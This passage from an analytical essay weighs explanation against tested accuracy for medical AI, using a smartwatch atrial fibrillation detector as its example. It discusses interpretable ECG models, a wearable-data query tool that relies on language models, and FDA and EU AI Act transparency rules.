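Holm thinks validation falls short wherever doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. Suppose an opaque system ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can say that the system is accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors need to explain what the treatments involve, but not the algorithm. That is a good answer for the 62-year-old's decision about a blood thinner, but it is less convincing when the software itself ranks the treatments,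 because the patient would want to weigh the reasons for the ranking.

### The "false hope" of explaining single predictions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam wrote the best-known criticism of explanations, a 2021 article about the "false hope" of current explanation methods in health care. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three writers accept that these methods can help people study a model's general behaviour, but not that the methods can help anyone judge a single prediction.

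Holm uses heat maps to show why explanations can mislead. A heat map of a lung scan shows which areas a model treated as important, but not what it detected there. The doctor will probably assume that the model detected the same thing they did. The heat map then seems to confirm the doctor's reading, even though it has added almost no information. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather see developers validate systems "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible".

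Babic and colleagues also object to how many of these explanations are made. Developers typically train a second, simpler model to imitate the black box's predictions, then use the simpler model's workings as the explanation. If it imitated the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so the two must differ somewhere. Doctors who rely on the explanation get what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false sense that they understand the system better.

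They don't favor tested performance over explanation for every use. If a hospital used an algorithm to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they think fairness would require a rule that everyone could know in advance, even if it were less accurate. For a network that identifies more than 15 rhythm disorders from ECGs, they think accuracy matters more than understanding. Most of the UK clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed about ECG software had similar priorities.

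*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) replies that an approximate explanation can still be useful. Human experts often can't report how they reached a judgment, and people rely on their explanations anyway. This argument defends explanations as a source of relevant information, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to dismiss a flag because of what the detector relied on, as in the case of the loose strap in the garden.

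Cinà and colleagues argue that the false-hope argument applies mostly to images. A clinician can judge whether a patient's glucose level makes sense as a reason, but a single pixel has no meaning. Sensor data include both kinds of input. One point on a PPG wave means as little as a pixel, so highlighting a stretch of the wave leaves the clinician to guess why it mattered, as a heat map does. "Minutes asleep" is more like a glucose level, although the watch only estimates it.

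As an alternative, Babic and colleagues suggest letting people change the inputs and request new outputs. The 62-year-old's doctor could rerun the detector on the same week without Saturday afternoon. If the flag disappears, it depended on that afternoon's data. The doctor would then learn part of what they wanted from an explanation without needing to know how the detector works internally.

### What testing reveals about an alert

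Suppose 10,000 people wear the watch and 100 of them have atrial fibrillation. The detector has a sensitivity of 98%, so it raises an alert for 98 of every 100 people with the disorder. Its specificity is also 98%, so it raises no alert for 98 of every 100 people without it.

| | Atrial fibrillation | No atrial fibrillation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 98 | 198 | 296 |
| No alert | 2 | 9,702 | 9,704 |

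The detector classifies 9,800 of the 10,000 wearers correctly. But only 98 of its 296 alerts are correct, or about one in three, because people without the disorder outnumber those with it 99 to 1. For nine in ten alerts to be correct, the detector could raise only about 11 false alerts among the 9,900 people without the disorder.

The share of alerts that are right also depends on who wears the watch. If 1,000 of the 10,000 wearers had atrial fibrillation, as might happen among much older people, the same detector would be right in 84% of its alerts. If only ten had it, fewer than 5% of alerts would be right. The doctor therefore needs figures for people of about the patient's age and health, because an average over all wearers could be badly misleading.

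No explanation of a single flag could supply these numbers. All 198 false alerts might come with a faithful explanation based on irregular gaps between pulses, and the gaps might be real, because other things can make a pulse irregular. The doctor can't tell from the table whether this patient is one of the 98 or one of the 198, but a one-in-three chance is easily enough to justify ordering an ECG.

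The example also shows that reliabilism is vague about which outputs have to be reliable. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, describes it as tolerating occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. This detector is reliable overall, but most of its alerts are wrong. A reliabilist has to specify the relevant outputs, which for the doctor are the alerts.

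### Whether anyone has done the testing

All of this assumes that somebody has measured how well the system performs. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for evidence on all 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and found a registered trial for 34. Twelve devices had posted results, and three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, but the paper's breakdown lists four as retrospective. Cardiovascular devices did better than most, with trials for 12 of 126, compared with 3 of 1,059 in radiology.

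The figure of three is easy to misread because most of the 34 trials measured something like diagnostic accuracy, which Abulibdeh and colleagues don't count as a patient outcome. The 62-year-old's doctor needs to know a watch's accuracy to interpret a flag. Outcomes matter more to a health service deciding whether to recommend such watches, since a correct alert may still not make anyone healthier. The search could also have missed companies' private tests and unregistered published studies, and it didn't include ordinary devices for comparison.

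*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* is more informative about accuracy testing. It covers 691 devices from 1995 to 2023. Reports stated the study type for only 53% of the devices and the sample size for 47%; where given, the median sample size was 300. Six devices had a reported randomised trial. Only 31 had reported demographic characteristics, so for more than 95% of the devices a doctor could not tell from these reports whether the test group included people like the patient.

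Skipping this work can have serious consequences. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis model, used by more than half of US hospitals, that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Although that model is not a wearable, a wearable could fail in the same way.

These findings don't refute the view, because London, Babic and their allies want more testing and can say that doctors should not rely on an untested system. But the view then can't justify relying on many of the products already on sale, at least on public evidence. A company that cites the view to avoid explaining its product should give its customers the test results.

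Good tests of rare conditions also have to be large. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose prospective studies with at least 500 people around the time of authorisation, then outcome trials with at least 2,000. If one wearer in 100 has atrial fibrillation, a study of 2,000 ordinary wearers would include about 20 people with it. A detector that misses one case in ten would have about a one-in-eight chance of catching all 20. Researchers can recruit extra patients with the disorder to measure sensitivity, but then the share of alerts that are correct in the study would not match the share in daily life.

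### Testing a language model

Ferrario and colleagues define a prediction task by its possible inputs and outputs and a loss function, which scores each output against the truth. This is simple for the watch's detector, which either raises an alert or doesn't, but harder for a language model, which can write anything. If the model says that atrial fibrillation is possible and that poor sleep probably triggered it, and the patient has the disorder but slept well, somebody has to decide whether that message counts as right. Experts can rate such messages, as they did with PH-LLM's sleep advice, but a good average rating doesn't show how often the model misses atrial fibrillation.

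A model's performance can also depend on how the wearer words the question. "Is my heart all right?" and "Could this be atrial fibrillation?" call for much the same judgment, but a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. The answer can also change when the same question is repeated word for word, as Kodathala and colleagues found with their sleep questions. A fair test would have to include many phrasings and repeat each one.

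It is also hard to say which system a test result applies to. Newer models soon replace the tested ones, as happened with WearableQA. A product can change even without a new model if its maker rewrites the hidden instructions or prepares the watch data differently. By Ferrario and colleagues' standard, each change creates a process whose reliability is unproven, so they want developers to report how stable performance is across updates.

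A reliabilist can reply that these are reasons to restrict how people use language models. A company could leave the decision about the alert to a tested detector and have the language model explain the result using only a fixed list of claims. It could also keep the same version in service until a new one has passed the same tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a review of safety measures for language models that also recommends concrete safeguards, such as identified sources, stated uncertainty and set rules for when to involve a person, over written justifications alone. These restrictions would make testing feasible, but the 62-year-old could no longer ask the model anything they liked about their week, which is much of the appeal of a language model.

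The other part of the reply is monitoring. Abulibdeh and colleagues want strict version control, checks for declining performance and rules about when a change requires new validation. Monitoring works best for false alerts, because people who get an alert tend to get an ECG. Missed cases are harder to spot. Suppose an update cut the detector's sensitivity from 98% to 80%. It would miss 20 people with atrial fibrillation instead of two, but the share of correct alerts would fall only from 33% to 29%, which a clinic might not notice. Giving ECGs to 500 randomly chosen wearers without an alert would find about one of the 20. Testing each new version before release on the same stored recordings, with known diagnoses, would be much cheaper.

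## The case for models that are interpretable by design

An opaque model stays opaque even after people explain and test it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes replacing such models when a wrong decision can seriously harm someone. She thinks people should instead use models that are interpretable by design, whose own computation they can follow.

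### Rudin's argument

Rudin mainly criticises explanations that consist of a second, simpler model built to imitate the black box. She argues, as do Babic and colleagues, that a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary, so if people still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell whether it is wrong for the current patient. Rudin concludes that the doctor can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

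Even when a model that imitates another gives the same outputs, it may get them from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

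This is a good argument against imitations, but some explanations don't imitate anything. Rerunning the detector without Saturday afternoon's data, for instance, gives an answer that is incomplete but not wrong. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations can leave out too much to be useful. She shows a photo of a husky with two nearly identical heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

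To get from "explanations are unreliable" to "use readable models", Rudin also needs readable models to be accurate enough. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her claim is mostly about structured data with "naturally meaningful features", such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. With data like that, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. On records from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous arrests performed about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The algorithm that found the rules looks for the list with the lowest value of

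error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect readable models in other fields. A finite dataset is rarely enough to identify one best model, so many different models may be almost equally accurate. The larger and more varied this group, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This seems plausible for tables of meaningful facts. But a ten-second ECG from 12 leads, sampled 100 times a second, is 12,000 numbers that mean little individually. Thousands of models could be accurate on such data without any being simple enough for a person to read.

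### How readable models perform on signals

Early ECG results were discouraging for Rudin's view. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2020) compared methods on PTB-XL, a large public collection of ECGs, and found that neural networks beat algorithms using predefined features "by a large margin". SensorFM's learned features also beat engineered ones on nearly every task with wearable data. However, a readable model can learn its features too, as long as they remain simple enough to inspect.

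Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse learned kernels for interpretable and efficient medical time series processing*, built such a model, called SMoLK, with Rudin as a co-author. It learns a set of template waves, each one to three seconds long. To find the parts of a PPG recording that movement has distorted, it works as follows:

1. It slides each template along the recording and scores how well they match at each moment.
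2. It adds a constant to each score and sets negative results to zero.
3. It multiplies each template's result by a learned weight and adds them all up.
4. It converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, smooths the result and uses a cut-off of 0.5 to separate clean stretches from distorted ones.

This could help the 62-year-old's doctor, who wants to know whether a loose strap spoiled Saturday afternoon's data. The smallest version has 12 templates, which a person can view on one page. Chen and colleagues measured how closely each model's markings overlapped with those of human annotators, where 1 is a perfect match. On recordings from everyday activities, the 12-template version scored 0.819, a 384-template version scored 0.869, and the best neural network scored 0.878. On recordings of people running on a treadmill, the scores were 0.689, 0.832 and 0.825, in the same order.

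The readable design can match a neural network, but the version that does so has 384 templates. A programmer can still calculate exactly how much each template added to the result, which is impossible with an ordinary deep network. Hardly anyone could keep 384 templates in mind, so "readable" here means that a person can check any part of the computation, even if they can't grasp all of it.

Chen and colleagues also trained SMoLK to detect atrial fibrillation from a single ECG lead and tested it on recordings from other hospitals. The 12-template version scored 0.780 and the 384-template version 0.802, compared with 0.761 for a neural network with 6.4 million parameters and 0.5 for guessing. For recognising other abnormal rhythms, however, the 384-template version scored 0.551 and the network 0.710. This is a serious weakness because other rhythm disorders can also make a pulse irregular.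 The study also doesn't show that a readable model could replace the watch's own detector, because Chen and colleagues used the pulse wave only to find distorted stretches.

For a related task, researchers mapped how much each part of an ECG contributed to the model's answer. The model had to recognise a slow connection between the upper and lower chambers of the heart, which doctors diagnose from a long gap between two waves. The maps highlighted that gap, although nobody had told the model about it. But the ECG version of the model also uses the strength of different frequencies across the whole trace, which the maps leave out. Someone who wants the complete computation has to look up the weights for those frequencies separately.

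### Components that already have names

A template wave is easy to draw, but a doctor may have no word for it. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, start from quantities that specialists already use. They split the data from a wristband into 11 components:

- **Heart rate:** its average level, and how much the time between beats changes from one beat to the next.
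- **Skin conductance:** its average level, slow changes, and the quick spikes that come with sweating.
- **Skin temperature:** its average level, rises and falls.
- **Movement:** its average level, ordinary activity and unusually strong movements.

The components measure average levels relative to the average in the training data. The simplest way to use them is to average each one over a short window, multiply it by a learned weight and add up the results. Suppose the weight for heart rate is 0.03 and someone's heart rate is 20 beats a minute above the training average. Heart rate then adds 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 to the score for "exercising", which anyone can check with a calculator.

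Kuschel and colleagues compared this weighted sum with two kinds of neural network. In one task, the models had to tell whether 14 volunteers were lying down or stepping, without the movement data, which would have made the task too easy. In the other, they had to recognise epileptic seizures in recordings from 37 patients. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tasks.

| Model | Readable? | Lying down or stepping | Seizure or no seizure |
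|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of components | Yes | 81.1% | 63.6% |
| Network using summary statistics | No | 95.4% | 82.6% |
| Network using the raw signals | No | 99.0% | 87.8% |

This is a large loss of accuracy, and nobody should rely on a seizure alarm that is right 63.6% of the time in a test where guessing gets 50%. But the comparison is somewhat biased against readable models. The weighted sum used only one average per component, so it couldn't use the order of events within a window. The researchers also kept the best of five training runs for each raw-signal network, and in the stepping task they used the evaluation data to decide when to stop training, which probably inflated the 99.0%. Rudin would say that a good analyst should study the readable model's mistakes, improve its features and try again. The study doesn't show how much of the gap that would close.

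Rudin proposes banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Given these results, the ban would not cover the seizure network. Her weaker proposal, which seems easier to defend, would require companies to report how accurate a readable alternative is. Hospitals would then know how much accuracy they gain from the black box, and companies would at least have to try building something simpler.

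Kuschel and colleagues prefer to keep the network and use the components to explain it. The components can be recombined into the original signal, so the researchers can shrink some of them, rebuild the signal and run the network on it again. They shrink as many as they can without changing the network's output by more than 0.01, and the components that remain are the explanation. Despite the name "inherently interpretable components", this is a post-hoc explanation, and the network stays as opaque as before. Removing the components marked as unimportant changed 0.2% of the predictions in the stepping task and none in the seizure task. This is a good sign, but the method already selects components that can be shrunk with little effect on the output.

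Skin temperature somewhat affected the seizure network's output, although it isn't an established sign of a seizure. Kuschel and colleagues suspect a hidden third factor, or an effect of blankets covering patients' wrists in the hospital. If so, the network has learned a shortcut, and a researcher could spot it because the component has a name people understand.

### Comparing a patient's ECG with real examples

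Doctors also learn to read ECGs from examples, and some networks are designed to work similarly. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one, *ProtoECGNet*, that covers all 71 labels in PTB-XL. It converts the patient's ECG into lists of numbers, compares these with stored prototypes taken from real training ECGs with known diagnoses, and combines the similarity scores into a prediction. A doctor can see the patient's trace beside the examples that most influenced the prediction. For the 52 labels that depend on the shape of the wave, the prototypes cover a little under a second, while for the 16 rhythm labels they cover the whole recording.

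In the newer version of *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), the network first learns common patterns from unlabelled ECGs and then assigns those patterns to diagnoses. On PTB-XL it scored 0.911 after further training on the labels, compared with 0.900 for a prototype model trained on those labels from the start. These scores suggest that a model can use examples and still be accurate, at least on ECGs.

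A prototype can be a real example and still give a doctor little information. Song and colleagues asked seven final-year medical students whether the prototypes were good examples of the diagnosis. The students approved of 66.4% of the prototypes from the model trained directly on labels and 91.4% of those from a version of ProtoSSL without the further training. The model trained directly on labels was nevertheless more accurate, at 0.900 against 0.881. Training for accuracy alone can apparently produce prototypes that help the model classify ECGs but that a doctor would not choose to teach from.

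Supporters of prototype-based models can reply that experts can check the prototypes before anyone uses the model. Two physicians rated every prototype in ProtoECGNet and generally found them clear and representative. Experts can't check post-hoc explanations in advance, because each new patient gets a new one.

Even with these ratings, the explanation faithfully shows which examples counted but not why the network scored them as similar to the patient's ECG. The network compares lists of numbers that have no names. Two traces might match because of the shape of a heartbeat or because the same type of machine recorded them, and *PhysioTRACE* found that such numbers can contain information about the recording device. ProtoSSL also calculates 994 similarity scores for every ECG, from 14 prototypes for each of 71 labels, so a doctor who sees the top three sees a small part of the computation.

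### Letting ordinary code do the measuring

None of these models can answer a question in plain language. The 62-year-old wants to ask about their week, and only a language model can handle whatever they type. Developers can still limit the language model's role by having ordinary code do the calculations.

AskWearables, the data-access product that Kodathala and colleagues tested in November 2026, works this way. Suppose the wearer asks, "Did I sleep less than usual last week?" A language model called the planner receives the question and a catalogue of 15 measurements, but none of the wearer's data. It writes a short query that names the measurement, the dates and one of eight operations, such as an average or a comparison with the wearer's baseline. Fixed code then checks what the wearer has agreed to share, does the calculation and returns a short summary, with warnings about things like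 missing days. Another language model turns that into an answer.

The code also defines "usual" exactly, as the range that contains the middle half of the values from the last 28 valid days on the same device. If there are fewer than 14 valid days, it sets no baseline. Running the same query on the same data within the same hour gives an identical summary, and the system records each query. A doctor who doubts the sleep figure could therefore ask someone to repeat the calculation.

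Other wearable-data agents give the language model more freedom. The Personal Health Insights Agent, from the project behind the PHIA questions, writes and runs new code for each question. A programmer can read that code, but nobody has tested it beforehand. Fixed operations are safer but much more limited. AskWearables can't calculate a median, for example, and 2,163 of the 4,000 PHIA questions need something it doesn't offer.

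On 100 questions about simulated people, nine language models averaged 97% with AskWearables and 83% when they received the full record as text. About half of that gain disappears after excluding runs that hit a length limit and a trend question whose answer key matched the product's own rule. Weaker models benefited most, with Meta's Llama 3.3 rising from 63% to 98%. AskWearables also made answers to the repeated sleep questions more consistent, with all five answers matching in 86% of cases, up from 49%.

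AskWearables did less well on the PHIA questions. On those it should have been able to answer, the average was 50%, compared with 56% for the full record, and GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 65% to 45%. One common cause of errors was that the code returned only "yes" or "no" when the answer should have been a number of days. Kodathala and colleagues then changed the system, and on a new set of questions six openly available models averaged 55% with either method. The two OpenAI models among them still did better with the full record. So a traceable calculation can also reduce accuracy, particularly for models that are already good at working with the data themselves.

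### Which sentences the doctor can trace

AskWearables refuses questions about ECGs and irregular-pulse alerts, which it treats as sensitive. But suppose a similar system had access to the 62-year-old's flag and produced the message below.

| Sentence | What someone can trace | What they can't trace |
|---|---|---|
| "Your watch flagged an irregular pulse on Saturday at 3:40 p.m." | The stored flag and its time | Why the detector raised it |
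| "You slept 5 hours 35 minutes a night last week." | The average of seven stored values | How the watch's software estimated each value |
| "That is less than usual for you." | The comparison with earlier nights | Why the message mentions sleep at all |
| "Atrial fibrillation is possible." | The flag, and test results for such flags if the system includes them | Why the model chose this diagnosis over others |
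| "Poor sleep probably triggered it." | Only the sleep figures | How the model got from short nights to a cause |

The first three sentences report stored values or calculations, although some of those values come from other opaque software. A developer could make the fourth traceable by having the code insert a tested figure, such as "about one in three of these alerts turns out to be atrial fibrillation". No calculation in the system produces the fifth. AskWearables can calculate the correlation between two measurements, but a single flag is too little data to correlate with sleep.

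The model that writes the message is still opaque, and it can get the facts wrong even when the code gets them right. AskWearables gave 29 wrong answers in 900 runs on the simulated people, and in 28 of those runs the language model had received a summary from the code. In one run, the summary listed a total of 29,680 steps and included a warning that this covered only four of the seven days, so the true total was unknown, but Llama 3.3 still answered 29,680. In other runs, models answered that someone had slept under six hours on at least one night, although every night in the data they received was longer.

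A defender of this design can point out that checking a short message against a short summary is much easier than checking it against 45 days of data. Software could block any number that doesn't appear in the summary. This check would have stopped another error in a later test, where a model made up a resting heart rate after the system had withheld all data. It would not have caught Llama's step count, because 29,680 was in the summary and only the warning was missing. Language models that interpret ECGs, such as ECG-R1, have a similar problem, since a report can contain a correct measurement but a wrong interpretation of it.

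A developer could avoid the problem in the most important sentences, including any warnings, by having the code write them too. The language model would then only interpret the wearer's question and choose from sentences people have approved. It could still choose badly, for instance by leaving out the warning about a loose strap, but it couldn't invent a cause. Telling the model to stay within the evidence is simpler and keeps the conversation more natural, but it relies on the model following the instruction.

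## What regulators require to be explained

Neither the United States nor the European Union bans opaque medical models, even for the high-stakes decisions that worry Rudin, but both require some transparency. A company may have to describe the system, such as its purpose, its inputs and the patients in its training data. It may have to explain a single output, such as why a watch flagged someone's pulse on a particular day. Or it may have to provide test results that show how well the system performs. Regulators often want the description and the test results, but they seldom require an explanation of a single output.

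### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA oversees it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, such software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system".
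2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition resembles Amann and colleagues' view that doctors need an explanation before they rely on a prediction. But a company that can't meet this condition may still sell its software if it follows the rules for devices. American law therefore exempts software that reads records from FDA oversight if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. People who put testing first have reason to dislike this exemption, because a clinician can review the basis for bad advice and still follow it.

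The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the four conditions. This guidance, dated 29 January, replaced a version from three weeks earlier, and it isn't binding. For the fourth condition, the agency recommends that companies describe in plain language:

- the software's purpose, its users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs and why that information is relevant
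- how developers built and validated it, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or corrupted data.

Most of this is information about the system, along with a summary of the evidence, but in one example the FDA also expects reasons for an individual output. The example is hypothetical software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Its developers disclose its purpose, its users and a summary of its performance. It still fails the fourth condition, partly because clinicians can't tell whether it was tested on independent data, which details from the record it considered, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

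A language model could easily list key variables for every recommendation, but the list might not be faithful, meaning that the variables on it might not have influenced the recommendation. The FDA notes that developers may need to run usability tests for this condition. Such tests can show whether clinicians understand the list, but not whether it is faithful, so a plausible but unfaithful list could pass. The problem hardly arises in the agency's example of software that suggests treatments for kidney failure, because that software bases its suggestions on a match between the patient's details and the criteria in a practice guideline.

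The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because clinicians would have too little time to review its advice. It cites automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because no alert came. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance dropped most of the language under which urgent uses automatically failed the third condition. But the agency now weighs urgency and the degree of automation under the fourth, so the change may make little difference to companies.

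### Why an explanation doesn't exempt a model that reads sensors

A model can fail the first condition even if its explanations are perfect. To the FDA, a signal acquisition system is any system that measures something in, on or outside the body for a medical purpose, such as ECG electrodes with their electronics. A "pattern" is a series of repeated measurements.

Two of the FDA's examples are very close to the 62-year-old's case. In the first, software diagnoses atrial fibrillation from five successive intervals between heartbeats, recorded by a Holter monitor, a portable ECG recorder. In the second, software uses the same intervals but only identifies a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up testing. The agency treats both as devices because both analyse a pattern, and it also considers both outputs too specific for the third condition, so no explanation could change either classification.

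The exemption relies on clinicians to check the software, and few clinicians can read a raw pulse wave. That is a good reason to treat signals differently, whether or not Congress had it in mind.

The rule is less clear for summaries of sensor data. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information and a continuous monitor's readings as a pattern, but acknowledges a continuum between them. In one of its examples, exempt software uses a lung patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up options such as an office visit, and shows the clinician how many days of step data are missing. Hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, however, count as a pattern. In another example, software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate, blood pressure or other wearable data is also a device, but the agency classifies it that way because its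 output is specific and time-critical, not because of the kind of data it uses.

A language model that receives a week of daily averages as text might therefore meet the first condition, but would fail it if an encoder gave it the pulse wave. Yet averaging can hide irregular beats and sensor faults, and a doctor can't review what the averaging removed. The FDA's advice to disclose missing or corrupted data helps with part of this problem, but only if the company kept track of what its software discarded.

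The exemption in section 520(o)(1)(E) also covers only software for health professionals. The FDA states that software meets the definition of a device if it gives patients or caregivers recommendations about a disease. Software that sends such recommendations to the wearer therefore can't qualify for the exemption, however well the recommendations are explained.

### Wellness features and chatbots

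A company can avoid the device rules more easily by not making medical claims. A different part of the same section excludes software that is solely for a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes. Some other low-risk wellness products are legally devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, this second group includes software that relates a healthy lifestyle to the risk or impact of certain chronic diseases.

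In January 2026 the FDA expressly included wearables in its wellness policy. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the agency now doesn't enforce its device rules for some non-invasive products that estimate values such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation or heart rate variability. To qualify, the company must limit the output to wellness uses, and the product must not endanger anyone or substitute for an FDA-authorised device. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, adds that companies must validate the outputs of wellness products, but the FDA doesn't check this evidence before the product goes on sale.

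In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band. According to the National Law Review, the agency alleged that WHOOP had marketed its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature without the required authorisation, and it cited the company's description of the insights as "medical grade". Six months later the agency named blood pressure among the values a wellness product may estimate. A feature with the same algorithm could therefore need authorisation or count as a wellness product, depending on how the company presents it. In either case, the company does not have to explain a particular estimate.

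Language models fit this scheme badly because users can ask them anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new wellness guidance doesn't specifically address products with AI. In January 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said of tools that simply provide information, like ChatGPT, "we're not going to outrun that lion", but added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). This suggests light regulation for a chatbot that answers general questions about atrial fibrillation. It is less clear what the agency would do about one that reads a person's watch data and then names the disorder.

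### What the FDA wants from devices

When software counts as a medical device and the FDA enforces its rules, the agency mainly requires evidence that the software is safe and effective. Many products reach the market by showing that they are similar enough to an existing device. The public evidence can be limited, and few devices have been tested in trials that measure patient outcomes.

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Logic here means how the device reached a result or the basis for a decision. The agencies want companies to consider what patients, clinicians and others need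 to know, and when. A warning about poor signal quality, for instance, is most useful next to the result it affects. The principles are voluntary, and the words "when available" allow for devices whose logic nobody can describe.

The FDA is also working out how to oversee devices that generate text. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed them in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when it considered mental health products. Much of the discussion was about how to test such products before sale and monitor them afterwards. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency suggested that makers of AI devices publish a "model card", a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The 62-year-old's doctor could learn about the model from such a card, but not about the specific message it generated.

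### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements according to risk. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. European device rules require such an assessment for most software that informs a diagnosis, so the watch's detector would probably be high-risk.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires companies to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, so a company whose system cannot do this could argue that it has nothing to describe.

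What Article 13 requires depends on what it means to interpret an output. On a weaker reading, doctors can interpret an alert if they know how seriously to take it, for example because they know that one in three alerts is correct. If they must also know why the detector raised the alert, few deep networks would comply. The weaker reading seems more likely, because Article 13 mostly covers facts about the system and mentions explanation only where applicable. People who want explanations can reply that the instructions are meant to support interpretation, and that a table of accuracy figures is a poor substitute for it. Courts haven't settled the question, and they have had no occasion to do so for medical devices because the article doesn't apply to those devices yet.

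Article 14, on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly and override it. The 62-year-old's doctor would be free to reject the flag, but the article doesn't guarantee the information to justify doing so, such as which hours of data the detector relied on. Article 15 requires companies to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions.

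The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, the duty to help deployers interpret an output therefore doesn't cover someone reading their own watch at home. However, European device rules separately require instructions that lay users can understand.

### When the AI Act will apply to medical devices

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. They will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to the uses listed in Annex III, such as some decisions about public benefits, from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 13 and 14 unchanged.

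One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards to follow. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

Many devices will be exempt from the requirements even after August 2028. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before that date, the European Union lets it go on selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A watch maker could leave an old detector unchanged for years. A company that replaces its language model every few months would probably lose the exemption quickly, though it could argue about which changes are significant. The rule gives companies a reason to avoid updates,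 including those that would make a product safer.

The requirements may also shrink before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where companies may follow other product rules instead of parts of Articles 9 to 15, if those rules protect people at least as well. The Commission has also proposed a bigger change as part of a reform of the device rules. It would move medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to devices directly, and the Commission would have to adopt a further act to bring any of them back.

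The European Parliament had backed a similar change during the Omnibus negotiations. MedTech Europe, which represents device companies, reports that the Council, where national governments vote, prevailed with its position that both sets of rules should apply. The association wants the device reform to resolve what it sees as duplication. Critics fear a gap in protection. Health Action International argued in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), published during the negotiations, that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies that earn money from independent assessments, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such assessments could create new risks for patients.

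For now, the main law companies have to follow is the EU's Medical Device Regulation. They must show through a clinical evaluation that their software performs as intended, and state its purpose, performance and limits in the instructions. The regulation doesn't give doctors or patients a right to know why the software produced a particular output.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

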